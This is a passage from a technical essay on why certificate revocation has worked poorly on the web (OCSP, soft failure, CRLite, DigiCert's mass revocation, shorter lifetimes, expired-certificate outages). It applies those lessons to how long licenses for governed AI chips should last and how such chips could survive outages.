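Once the authority discovers that a chip's identity has been copied, it can revoke the certificate, but that disables the original chip along with the copies. A website whose key has leaked can generate a new one and get a new certificate within minutes, but nobody can change a key in a chip's fuses, so the only remedy is a new chip. That is fair if the owner made the copy, but not if someone extracted the key before the chip was sold or while it was in for repair. The damage is smaller if only the attestation key leaked, because the authority could then demand new firmware, which would give the chip a new attestation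 key. New firmware would not stop someone with the device identity key, who could certify another attestation key.

A copied device key does not let anyone forge a license, because chips in both of Petrie's designs check licenses with the authority's public key. An owner who extracted every device key in a data center could lie about which chips were asking, but would still need the authority's approval. The exceptions are Petrie's backup blocks with pre-shared secrets. Anyone who read the secret from one of those blocks could forge licenses for it and for any other block with the same secret.

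## Why has revocation worked poorly on the web?

Nvidia's status service reports a chip's certificate as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Those are also the three answers of the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which browsers used for years to check whether a CA had withdrawn a website's certificate. Chrome stopped making most of these checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. The cryptography had worked well enough, but getting the answer to the browser was a problem.

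A website's owner asks the CA to revoke a certificate when the private key may have leaked, and the CA should revoke one on its own when it finds that it made a mistake. Revocation does not change the certificate, so a thief's copy keeps the same dates and valid signature. A browser can learn of the revocation only from a separate message.

### Lists and status servers

The older kind of message is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a file that the CA signs and republishes on a schedule. It contains the serial number and revocation date of each unexpired certificate the CA has revoked, and the date by which the next list should appear. A certificate normally includes the address of the relevant list. A browser that checks the list downloads it, verifies the CA's signature, confirms that the list is current and searches it for the certificate's serial number.

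Revocation lists are always somewhat out of date. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reproduces one that Let's Encrypt published in April 2026, which was valid for nine days. If Let's Encrypt revoked another certificate an hour after a browser saved that list, the browser could keep accepting the certificate for almost nine days.

Revocation lists can also be bulky. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months. Half the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but the small ones covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser needed a 51 KB list. For the average certificate from GoDaddy, a large CA, it needed a list of about 1.2 MB, which takes two seconds to download at 5 megabits a second. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. Saving the lists didn't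 help much, since 95% of them expired within a day.

OCSP cut the download to under a kilobyte, because the browser sends the CA a serial number and the CA returns a signed reply about that certificate alone. But the browser has to wait for the reply before it can load the page. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Google engineer Adam Langley on his blog ImperialViolet, put the median wait at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. A page often loads content from several domains, and each one needs its own check.

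Each OCSP query also tells the CA which internet address is visiting which website. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service. Let's Encrypt did not keep the information, but a court or government could have ordered it to. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak, or more than 140,000 a second.

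Even a prompt OCSP response could mislead. A status of "good" means only that the CA has not revoked that serial number, and a server may return it for a certificate the CA has no record of issuing. Browsers in Iran reached DigiNotar's server to check the forged Google certificate, but the checks did not help because DigiNotar did not yet know the certificate existed and so had not revoked it. Responses could also be out of date. The sample response that APNIC reproduces was valid for seven days.

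### Why soft failure defeats the check

When a browser gets no answer to a revocation check, it can refuse to open the page (hard failure, or failing closed) or open it anyway (soft failure, or failing open). Almost every browser chose soft failure.

Browsers had sensible reasons not to be strict, meaning not to reject a certificate whenever a revocation check went unanswered. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often show a login page over an encrypted connection while blocking everything else, including the CA's status server, so a user with a strict browser could never log in. A CA's server might also break down. Even a low failure rate would cause problems. If, hypothetically, 1% of queries went unanswered for innocent reasons and each page needed 20 of them, a strict browser would have trouble with about 18% of pages. Langley's ImperialViolet post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds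 that strict browsers would make status servers an attractive target, since disabling one would make many websites unreachable.

But soft failure makes the check useless against the people it is meant to stop. Suppose a thief steals the private key for bank.example, and the bank finds out and has its certificate revoked. The thief sets up a free Wi-Fi network in a café. When a customer connects and opens the bank's site, the thief's machine answers with the revoked certificate and signs the browser's nonce with the stolen key. The browser sends an OCSP query to the CA through the thief's network, and the thief drops it. After a short wait, the browser opens the page. The thief can't forge a "good" reply, because the CA signs its replies, but doesn't need one, because the browser accepts the certificate when no reply arrives.

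To use a revoked certificate against someone, an attacker must already be able to intercept that person's traffic to the site, and an attacker who can do that can nearly always block the revocation check too. A government that controls the cables into a country can do both. ImperialViolet compares soft failure to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

A few attackers can intercept traffic to a website but not to the CA, for example by changing the site's DNS records. They have other ways around the revocation check. They can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and send it with the certificate until the reply expires. They can also apply for a new certificate, because they can pass a CA's test for control of the site. If the owner gets that certificate revoked, the attackers can apply to another CA.

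Liu and colleagues still favored hard failure. They thought it would show users the real risk and lead customers to put pressure on CAs with unreliable servers, and they pointed out that CAs could spread their replies over many machines to withstand attacks. Spreading replies helps more with overloaded servers than with hotel Wi-Fi, where the CA's server is working but the browser can't reach it.

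Another approach, called stapling, was to have the website fetch the OCSP reply for its own certificate and send both to the browser. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but the thief in the café can just leave the reply out. To prevent that, a site could ask its CA for a certificate with a "Must-Staple" marker, which requires the browser to reject the certificate unless a recent reply comes with it. The check then fails closed without a query from the browser, but only at sites that set up Must-Staple and in browsers that enforce it. In 2015, only about 3% of certificates were hosted exclusively on servers that supported stapling. Let's Encrypt planned to end support for Must-Staple on 7 May 2025, according to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*.

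### What happened after Heartbleed

Revocation also depends on website owners asking for it. In April 2014, the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug gave a large share of them a reason to. The bug was in a feature that let a browser test a connection by sending a short message, which the server would send back. An attacker could send one byte and state that the message was 65,535 bytes long. The server then returned that byte and about 64 KB of adjacent memory, which sometimes included the site's private key. Servers kept no record of these messages, so no owner could rule out key theft.

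Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, treated the Heartbleed bug as a natural experiment, since every affected site owner should have fixed the software, replaced the certificate and revoked the old one at about the same time. They used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept the 628,692 valid certificates for the million most popular domains. They also tested the servers for the bug and worked out which of the repaired ones had probably been vulnerable.

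Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys the Heartbleed bug could have exposed. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced 27% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. Of the certificates that owners seem to have replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% remained unrevoked, so anyone who had stolen the old key could still use it. In 4% of cases the new certificate had the same key as the old one, which made the replacement pointless. Some of the unrevoked certificates were valid until 2020.

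People caused most of the delays. Revocations dipped each weekend, even in the weeks right after Heartbleed was announced, although 95% of the revocation lists that Zhang and colleagues downloaded were less than a day old. Three weeks is a short period, and a vulnerable key isn't necessarily a stolen one, so some owners may have judged the risk too small to act on. But they couldn't tell whether their keys had been stolen, and Heartbleed was very widely publicized.

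Liu and colleagues, largely the same team, then studied how website owners, CAs and browsers each handled revocation. Their scans ran to March 2015 and covered about 5.1 million valid website certificates. Owners had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired ones, compared with about 1% before Heartbleed. A few sites, including some belonging to Apple and Adobe, were still using certificates that their owners had revoked.

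To test the browsers, the team created its own root, installed it on each test machine and built 244 test cases. In some, the CA had revoked the website's certificate or one of the intermediates. In others, the list or the status server was unreachable. The team ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and no browser handled every case correctly. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not check whether the certificate had been revoked. No mobile browser checked for revocation at all. The team also found 18 intermediates that gave no address for either a list or a status server, so neither method could revoke them.

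According to Liu and colleagues, website administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked whether they had been revoked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because administrators rarely revoked them.

### Lists that browser makers push

Those results are more than ten years old, and browsers have since improved a good deal by receiving revocation data in advance instead of requesting it when they connect to a site. Google's crawlers collect the CAs' revocation lists, and Chrome's automatic update system delivers a selection called a CRLSet. To defeat it, the thief in the café would have had to block the customer's updates continuously from the time of the revocation, whereas an OCSP query only has to be blocked during the attack.

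CRLSets are weak because they leave out most revocations. Google capped the file at 250 KB in 2015, and Liu and colleagues found 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations in it, or one in 280. It included 41 of the 392 revocations for the thousand most popular domains. Google also removed entries early, a median of 187 days before the certificate expired. Coverage has grown since, but only slightly as a share of all revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that recent CRLSets contain 35,000 of four million revocations, a little under 1%.

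Mozilla began with OneCRL, a revocation list that covers only intermediate certificates and had eight entries in 2015. Even a short list can help a lot, because one stolen intermediate key threatens every website.

For ordinary certificates, Langley had hoped to send browsers only the revocations where someone else might have the private key and to skip the administrative ones, but CAs rarely label the reasons for revocation reliably. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, according to Mozilla. The list therefore has to include every revocation, and the three thousand CRLs that CAs publish come to about 300 MB.

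CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025, gets this down to about 300 KB a day. It does so by not storing the serial numbers. Liu and colleagues had suggested a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that starts out as all zeros. The browser maker runs each revoked certificate through several hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. The browser later does the same calculation for the certificate in front of it. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate is definitely not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other certificates may have set those bits by chance. A false alarm rate of ε takes about

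1.44 × log₂(1/ε) bits

for each certificate in the set. A rate of 1% takes 9.6 bits, or 1.2 bytes, while an entry in an ordinary CRL averaged 38 bytes.

A browser that wrongly rejected 1% of working websites would soon lose its users. Liu and colleagues proposed that the browser confirm each alarm against the full CRL. Mozilla avoids this by testing all the valid certificates in advance, which is possible because public logs now record the certificates that browsers accept. It finds the ones that would cause false alarms and includes a second filter that corrects them. The actual design uses a more compact kind of filter, but the principle is the same. Every 45 days, Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot that covers four million revocations, or about one byte each. It checks for changes every 12 hours and downloads small updates between snapshots.

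CRLite checks for revoked certificates inside the browser, so the check doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting and an attacker has no query to block. It is also faster than OCSP. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as Firefox moved from OCSP to CRLite. Mozilla has since begun bringing CRLite to Firefox for Android.

With pushed lists in place, CAs have been closing their OCSP servers, which industry rules no longer require. Google's CA postponed closing its servers until 1 May 2026 after some users asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025). CAs still publish CRLs, but now mainly for browser makers to process. Software that doesn't receive pushed lists still has to wait for updates, as *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* warned.

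### DigiCert's five days

A pushed list can contain only certificates that the CA has revoked, and CAs find it hard to revoke certificates that their customers are using. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a fault in one of its domain checks. The customer had to add a record containing a random value to the domain's DNS entries, and in one version of the check the value had to start with an underscore, which DigiCert had left out. Ordinary website names can't start with an underscore, so the requirement stops someone who is allowed only to choose a subdomain from passing the check by using the random value as the subdomain's name.

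DigiCert (2024) announced that it would revoke the affected certificates. The 83,267 certificates belonged to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. Most had probably been issued to the right owners, but industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them all.

According to Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), the company's report on Mozilla's bug tracker, that clock started at 22:36 UTC on 29 July, when DigiCert notified its customers. One of them, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites that American companies use to administer employee benefits. Alegeus sued for breach of contract in Utah, complaining of unreasonable effort for itself and its customers, and obtained a temporary restraining order that could postpone the revocation for up to seven days, according to Heise's *DigiCert*. A judge can grant such an order after hearing only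 one side. The applicant must show, among other things, likely irreparable harm and a likelihood of winning the case, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). DigiCert recorded the order at 19:01 UTC on 30 July, less than 21 hours after its notice.

The lawsuit concerned one customer, but 51 minutes later DigiCert gave all of them up to 120 hours to replace their certificates. It said this was because customers who ran critical infrastructure could not replace theirs in time. DigiCert first tried to separate these customers from the rest, but so many claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff couldn't review the claims before the new deadline. It finished revoking the certificates on 3 August and had resolved its dispute with Alegeus by then.

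Customers had been slow to replace their certificates for mundane reasons. Some took DigiCert's email for a phishing attempt, others said it never arrived, and most still did the replacement by hand. One commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. Revoking first would also have cut off the infrastructure DigiCert was worried about, over a fault that had probably let few impostors through, if any.

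Browser makers were also reluctant to enforce the deadline. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions to the industry's rules, but that it would not penalize the delay by itself. In 2020, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than three million certificates because of a bug in one of its checks, but revoked only 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021). Mozilla tightened its policy in March 2025 to press CAs to revoke on time and prepare for mass revocations, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (2025).

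If a licensing authority found a fault in its own checks, customers with running data centers would make the same pleas, and a court could presumably order the authority to keep signing.

### Shorter lifetimes

If revocation is unreliable, a CA can issue certificates that expire soon. Langley's *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011) proposed certificates that last a few days. To revoke one, the CA would not renew it.

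The industry has moved in this direction slowly. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 in three steps. The vote closed in April 2025 with 25 CAs in favor, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the date of each step. The last column below is half the maximum lifetime, which is the average time a certificate has left if its key leaks at a random moment and nobody revokes it.

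| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

CAs are keeping slightly ahead of the schedule. DigiCert now limits certificates to 199 days and will lower the limit to 99 on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt is moving from 90 days to 45.

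The ballot's sponsors called expiry dates "incredibly reliable" compared with status services. The date is inside the certificate, so the browser can check it against its own clock without needing a message that an attacker could block. Frequent renewal also pushes customers to automate, and the lack of automation was DigiCert's main problem in 2024.

APNIC argues that a 45-day limit on certificate lifetimes is hardly any better than a 90-day limit at stopping attackers, who now work in minutes or hours. That is fair for quick thefts, but shorter lifetimes do more about slow problems, such as a domain that changes hands while the previous owner still has a valid certificate. Shorter lifetimes also help less than the table suggests if the site renews with the same key, since a thief who has that key can use it with each new certificate. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement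 certificates in 2013 and 2014 reused the old key. Frequent renewal limits the damage only if the site changes its key every time or after somebody notices the theft.

### Programs signed before the theft

CAs also have to revoke code-signing certificates, and soft-fail checks are somewhat useful for them. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's internet connection, so the revocation check will usually get through. ImperialViolet describes this as the one case where online revocation checking makes sense.

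Revocation is harder for existing programs. A website presents its certificate on every visit, so replacing the certificate solves the problem at once, but a program may sit on a disk for ten years with the signature it had on release. If the system rejected every program whose certificate had expired or been revoked, a lot of legitimate software would stop working.

Code-signing systems usually use timestamps to handle programs whose certificates have since expired or been revoked. When a publisher signs a program, an independent server signs a statement of the time. The system then accepts the program if it was signed before the certificate expired or the revocation took effect. The publisher can't supply the date itself, because a thief with the key could write any date, much as WoSign back-dated its certificates.

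When a signing key is stolen, somebody has to choose the date from which its certificate is revoked. Suppose a thief copies the key in March and the publisher finds out in September. If the revocation applies from September, malware that the thief signed and timestamped before then still passes verification. If it applies from March, the publisher's own releases since March stop working until it signs them again. Often nobody knows when the theft happened, so the only safe choice is the day the certificate became valid.

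eMudhra's two weak code-signing keys show the problem well. Revoking them only from October 2026 would have spared anything an attacker had signed and timestamped since April 2025. Rejecting everything cost nothing, because by its own account eMudhra had not yet used those keys for customers, but a CA in regular business would have broken its customers' programs as well.

Petrie's 2024 design uses a minimum version number for chip firmware, which serves much the same purpose as an expiry date but doesn't depend on dates, so it suits a chip that has no trusted clock.

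### Devices that can carry on without the news

Pushed revocation lists work for Firefox because its users want them. The updates arrive in the background, and an outside attacker would have to keep blocking them, perhaps for weeks. Nvidia's status service could work for a licensing authority because the authority would also want the information.

Unlike a browser's user, the owner of a chip that checked a list of revoked licenses may want to block the list. Langley's argument for pushed lists, that constant blocking is hard, does not apply to someone who controls the chip's only connection. If the chip kept working when no list arrived, blocking the list would defeat revocation, as blocking the OCSP query does in the café example. If the chip stopped, it would in effect be running on an expiring license, and its designers would have to decide how long each license should last.

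## How long should a chip license last?

An "off" signal might never reach a stolen chip, so the authority can stop the chip only by letting its license expire. Petrie calls the 2025 design a "deadman's switch" for this reason.

The length of a license determines both how long a smuggler can keep computing after the authority refuses a renewal and how long a lawful owner can keep computing after the authority's servers fail. The chip can't distinguish the two cases, because in both it receives no new license.

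### Licenses that count work

A web certificate expires on a set date, but the licenses in both of Petrie's designs expire through use. A chip uses none of its license while it is powered off, so a saved license could still work years later.

If licenses had an expiry date, saved ones would eventually stop working. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a signed license with both a compute budget and an expiry, and the device halts when either runs out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists an expiration among the things a license could contain. But a date helps only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't set back, and AI chips normally get the time from a server the owner controls. Neither of Petrie's designs includes a protected clock, so the calculations below assume licenses that limit only the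 amount of work.

### Work left after a refusal

Petrie's sample license lasts about 6.8 days at full speed. Suppose the authority stops renewing when an owner has just started one license and has three more saved for the same chip. The chip can then run for another 4 × 6.8 = 27 days. In general, a chip with n spare licenses of length L can run for at most

(n + 1)L

after a refusal. The current license will be half used on average, so the typical figure is half a license less, or about 24 days here. Slowing the clock makes the licenses last longer but adds no work.

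In 27 days, 10,000 H100s could do about 9.4 × 10^24 training operations if each ran at 40% of its maximum speed of roughly 10^15 per second. That is just under the 10^25 above which, according to Ansari, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. With no spares, the same chips would do at most a quarter as many operations.

Leftover licenses would also delay a worldwide halt like the one *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes. If every owner held three spares, the last chips would stop almost four weeks after governments decided on the halt.

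An owner could save far more than three licenses if nobody checked. If the authority sent a license every week for a chip that sat without power for a year, the owner could later run the chip for almost a year without further permission.

### Preventing reuse and stockpiling

The rising license ID in the firmware design stops an owner from reusing a license, but not from saving licenses 8, 9, 10 and 11 and using them in order. If a license goes missing on its way to the owner, the authority can sign a replacement with the same ID, because the chip will accept only one of the two.

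The chip records the IDs of used licenses in one-way fuses, and it may have few fuses to spare. A signed record in ordinary memory would not work instead, because the owner could save a copy before using a license and restore it afterwards.

In the 2025 paper, Petrie counts one fuse bit for each license. Running a chip constantly for five years on the sample license would therefore use 268 bits, and a chip with 100 spare bits would run out after 22 months. To last five years, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licenses of 18 days each, and a chip with 30 would need licenses of two months. The number of spare fuses on existing chips may therefore set a minimum license length, whatever the authority would prefer.

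The nonce-based version of the firmware design avoids the memory problem. It also stops an owner from collecting licenses for later restarts, because the chip has not yet generated the requests.

The 2025 design leaves another way to stockpile, because a block adds each license to its allowance and Petrie doesn't set a maximum. An owner who expected the authority to start refusing licenses could build up months of permission by requesting licenses for blocks that still had plenty of allowance. The block could prevent this by ignoring any license that would take its allowance above a cap, such as eight days' work. The cap would also limit the damage if the authority signed too many licenses by mistake.

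To deal with licenses saved as files, Petrie proposes that the authority ask for attested proof of use before signing more. If the authority has signed licenses up to ID 20 and the chip has used them up to 18, the owner still has two, and the authority can wait. This works well in the firmware design because the chip loads a new license only when it starts or when its meter reaches zero, so an owner can't load three at once to make them look used. They can restart the chip to move to the next license early, but the chip then discards what was left of the old one.

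### What a restart costs

A chip in either design loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. To keep the allowance safely, the chip would need permanent memory that it could rewrite but its owner couldn't. Both designs can also discard the allowance when they detect signs of tampering, so a false alarm has the same effect as a restart.

A restart at a random moment wastes half a license on average, or 3.4 days for Petrie's sample license. An owner who restarts each chip once a month would need about 11% more licenses than the chips' running time alone requires. The authority has to allow for these extra licenses, but unless it asks for proof of use, an owner could report restarts that never happened and save up the licenses.

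Restarts also use up permanent resources in some of the 2025 design's backup blocks. For blocks that count licenses in fuses, Petrie allows 2,000 bits for daily licenses over five years, which leaves room for about 175 restarts. The blocks with 10,000 secret bits get one license a month, and Petrie's total of roughly 100 licenses leaves room for about 40 restarts in five years. Each license beyond that total reveals more of the secret than Petrie planned for.

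A chip with several kinds of block would stop working when its shortest licenses ran out, because it needs most of its blocks to compute correctly. The monthly licenses would matter only if an attacker had defeated the blocks with shorter licenses. An owner whom the authority had refused a new license could then keep using the chip for up to another month.

The worst case for a lawful owner is a storm that cuts off both power and the internet. Licenses that last for days help with network failures, but a chip that loses power also loses its allowance. Under the 2025 design, the chip could not use a license prepared in advance, because each block generates a new nonce. The whole data center would sit idle until somebody carried the nonces out and the licenses back. Under the firmware design, a spare license in permanent memory would get the chip running again immediately.

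### The signing load

Shorter licenses require more signatures. The 12-hour licenses that Petrie assumes for the 2025 design need about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. Weekly licenses would need about 1,650 a second, and hourly licenses about 278,000.

Those rates are high but not absurd. At its peak, Let's Encrypt's certificate status service handled more than 140,000 requests a second, although it could send the same signed reply many times, which a licensing authority could not do.

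The authority could cut the load by signing once for each chip. It would hash the chip's 1,000 nonces, combine the hashes in pairs until only one remained, and sign that one. Each block would receive the signature and the ten hashes it needed to confirm that its own nonce was included. A million chips would then need only about 23 signatures a second, but the ten hashes would add 320 bytes to what each block receives, and each block would need more circuitry to check them.

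The authority also needs spare capacity for emergencies. If a data center with 10,000 chips lost power, its blocks would request ten million licenses as soon as power returned. If the authority could spare a tenth of its 23,000 signatures a second, it would take 72 minutes to sign them. If every chip in the scheme restarted at once, signing their licenses would take 12 hours even at the full rate.

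### What happens when a certificate expires by accident

Nobody has run a large number of licensed AI chips, so the best evidence on failed renewals comes from ordinary devices and software whose certificates expired. The best-known cases are famous because they went badly, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often renewals fail. They do give a fair idea of how long a difficult repair can take.

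At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software failed. The outage affected 25 million direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK communications regulator, Ofcom. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and finished at 3:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure.

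O2 had tested the software before accepting it, but the tests were not designed to find an expiry date in a supplier's code, and nobody had told O2 about the date. Ofcom therefore found no breach of O2's duties. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reported that the same fault affected people in more than 11 countries, including Japan. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds in compensation from Ericsson.

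Firefox accepts add-ons, such as ad blockers and tab managers, only if Mozilla has signed them. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired on 4 May 2019. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, between 40% and 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

Mozilla knew the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*). But the signing team believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates, so it expected the old add-ons to keep working. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traces the confusion to an earlier incident, after which Firefox stopped checking the dates on some certificates but not on intermediate certificates. Mozilla had never tested how the browser would behave on a future date.

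Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* explains that signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so engineers made a new intermediate certificate with the old one's name and public key, which made the existing signatures valid again. Someone had to drive to the offline HSM that held the root key. A few attempts then produced the wrong certificate, and each one took an hour or two of testing. Mozilla sent out the fix in less than nine hours, and most users received it within another 6 to 12.

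Mozilla had some luck because Firefox rechecks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so Mozilla could tell browsers that had not yet rechecked to skip the check. But some users lost data that their add-ons had stored, and the complete repair took eight versions of the fix and six new releases of Firefox.

On 9 March 2025, an intermediate certificate for Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which stream video and sound to televisions and speakers, expired after ten years. Users saw a message that their device was untrusted, and Cluley (2025) points out in *Chromecast chaos* that many people would then try a factory reset. That made things worse, because a reset device could not be set up again.

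Google (2025) began sending out new firmware on 13 March, according to updates on its support forum, and announced on 17 March that devices that had not been factory reset should work again. Devices that had been reset needed a new version of Google's phone app, which reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the expiry. Google did not say in these updates how many devices were affected, though users guessed millions. One forum user advised setting the phone's date back to 1 March. If that worked, it illustrates why an expiry date gives little protection when the owner controls the clock.

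**Windows PCs, 2026.** Secure Boot, which checks that a PC's startup software has a trusted signature, relied on Microsoft certificates from 2011. These expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Most Windows PCs used them, and some older PCs would get no replacement certificates, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot certificates from 2011 expire June 24*. The expiry was planned, and Microsoft had been sending out new certificates dated 2023.

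PCs without the new certificates still start. They run normally and get ordinary updates but can no longer receive new protections for the startup process, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Maldonado (2026) reported the same in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* on 24 October. By then, all four of the old certificates had expired.

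Secure Boot therefore failed open, while Firefox, O2's software and the Chromecasts failed closed. No PCs stopped working, but a PC that misses the update will become less secure over the years, perhaps without its owner noticing. A licensed chip can't fail open, because the license would then have no effect.

Windows will have a stricter expiry in 2027, when the certificates that PCs use to recognize Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that PCs without recent updates will then lose access to the update service, which is how most of them would have received the fix. Microsoft published the notice seven months ahead, and administrators can still download the updates from a separate catalog and install them by hand.

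### How the same mistakes could stop licensed chips

The Firefox failure could not happen inside the chips in Petrie's designs, because they check licenses against a fixed public key that has no expiry date. It could happen in the systems around them. The website that takes license requests has its own certificate, which could expire. If the authority used short-lived working keys, someone would have to renew them on time. If the authority checked Nvidia's attestation certificates before issuing each license, one expired certificate high in the chain might lead it to refuse every chip of the same model at once.

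After such an error, chips would keep running until they used up their allowances, which would give the authority time to fix it if it noticed. The authority should therefore monitor for a fall in successful renewals, because complaints about halted chips would come much later. It should also run its whole system, including copies of the chips, with the date set a month ahead and again with it set a year ahead, which is the kind of test Mozilla lacked.

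Restarting licensed AI chips during an outage could make things worse, as factory resets did for Chromecast users. Engineers often restart chips that misbehave, and under the 2025 design a restart sets every block's allowance to zero. If the fault was in the authority's server, the chips could have kept running until it was fixed, but restarting them would shut them down immediately. Error messages on licensed chips should warn against restarting.

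### Ways to survive an outage

**Grace periods.** A chip could keep running for a week after its license ran out, but this would also give an extra week to anyone the authority had refused. It would be better for the chip to allow a grace period only once or twice in its lifetime and record each use with a fuse. That would still cover a rare disaster while limiting the extra time a smuggler could get.

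**Staggered expiry.** Firefox installations ran their checks at different times of day, so Mozilla could still protect some users. An authority could likewise spread renewals over the week, so that a one-day outage would affect only about 15% of chips on Petrie's sample license with no spares. It makes more sense to renew all the chips in a cluster together and stagger the clusters, because large training runs divide one job among thousands of chips, and a single stopped chip can hold up the rest. If 10,000 chips in one cluster had evenly spread expiry times, one would stop every 59 seconds once renewals failed.

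A chip that slows to 1% speed when its license expires, as in RAND's scheme, would still do the equivalent of 3.65 days of full-speed work over a year, which is less than one of Petrie's sample licenses would allow. At 10% speed it would do more than 36 days of work, which is worse than letting the owner keep three spare licenses. A mode slow enough to be safe against smugglers is therefore too slow to keep most businesses going, though it might let engineers save their work and test the chips.

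*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more selective "baseline ruleset", a basic set of safe actions that a chip could still perform after its license expired. The chip could work in a small cluster with too little outside bandwidth to join a larger one. It could also run particular programs that the authorities had signed in advance as safe, such as one AI model with its safeguards in place. A hospital whose usual model had been signed could keep using it through an outage of any length. But nobody can force an owner to update the baseline rules, so a loophole in them might stay open permanently. The chip would also need a processor that could recognize programs and measure clusters, which neither of Petrie's designs has.

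A second issuer could license chips when the first is unreachable. If each were unreachable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be unreachable only 0.01% of the time. The backup would need an up-to-date list of refused owners, or those owners would all apply there instead. It would also need different software, so that one fault couldn't disable both issuers. Ericsson's fault affected customers in many countries because they had all installed the same product.

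Licenses can be delivered without the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes taking them on a physical drive to a data center with no outside connection, and Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers for emergencies. Under the firmware design, a courier could bring several weeks' licenses in one trip. Under the 2025 design, someone would first have to carry the nonces out of the data center. For 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, the nonces come to 160 MB and the returning signatures to about 640 MB, which fits easily on a memory stick. But if the round trip takes a day and licenses last 12 hours, the chips will be idle about half the time.

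### Choosing a length

By issuing many short licenses instead of a few long ones, an authority can come closer to both stopping refused owners quickly and protecting lawful owners from outages. Suppose an owner keeps n spare licenses of length L and replaces each as soon as the chip starts to use it. An outage does the most harm if it begins just before a replacement arrives, when the chip has only nL of work left. A refusal takes longest to stop the chip if it comes just after a replacement arrives, when the chip has (n + 1)L left. The gap is always one license, so shorter licenses make it smaller.

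For example, one spare weekly license guarantees seven days of cover and allows up to 14 days of unauthorized use. Seven spare daily licenses also guarantee seven days but allow at most eight days of unauthorized use. Under the 2025 design, the cap on stored allowance would replace spares. A cap of eight days with daily top-ups gives the same result as the daily licenses, provided the chip doesn't lose power.

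The table assumes a chip that runs constantly at full speed.

| License length | Spares held | Longest unauthorized use after a refusal | Outage that every chip can outlast | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 1 day | 12 hours | 3,650 |
| 1 day | 1 | 2 days | 1 day | 1,825 |
| 1 day | 7 | 8 days | 7 days | 1,825 |
| 6.8 days | 1 | 13.6 days | 6.8 days | 268 |
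| 6.8 days | 3 | 27.2 days | 20.4 days | 268 |
| 30 days | 1 | 60 days | 30 days | 61 |

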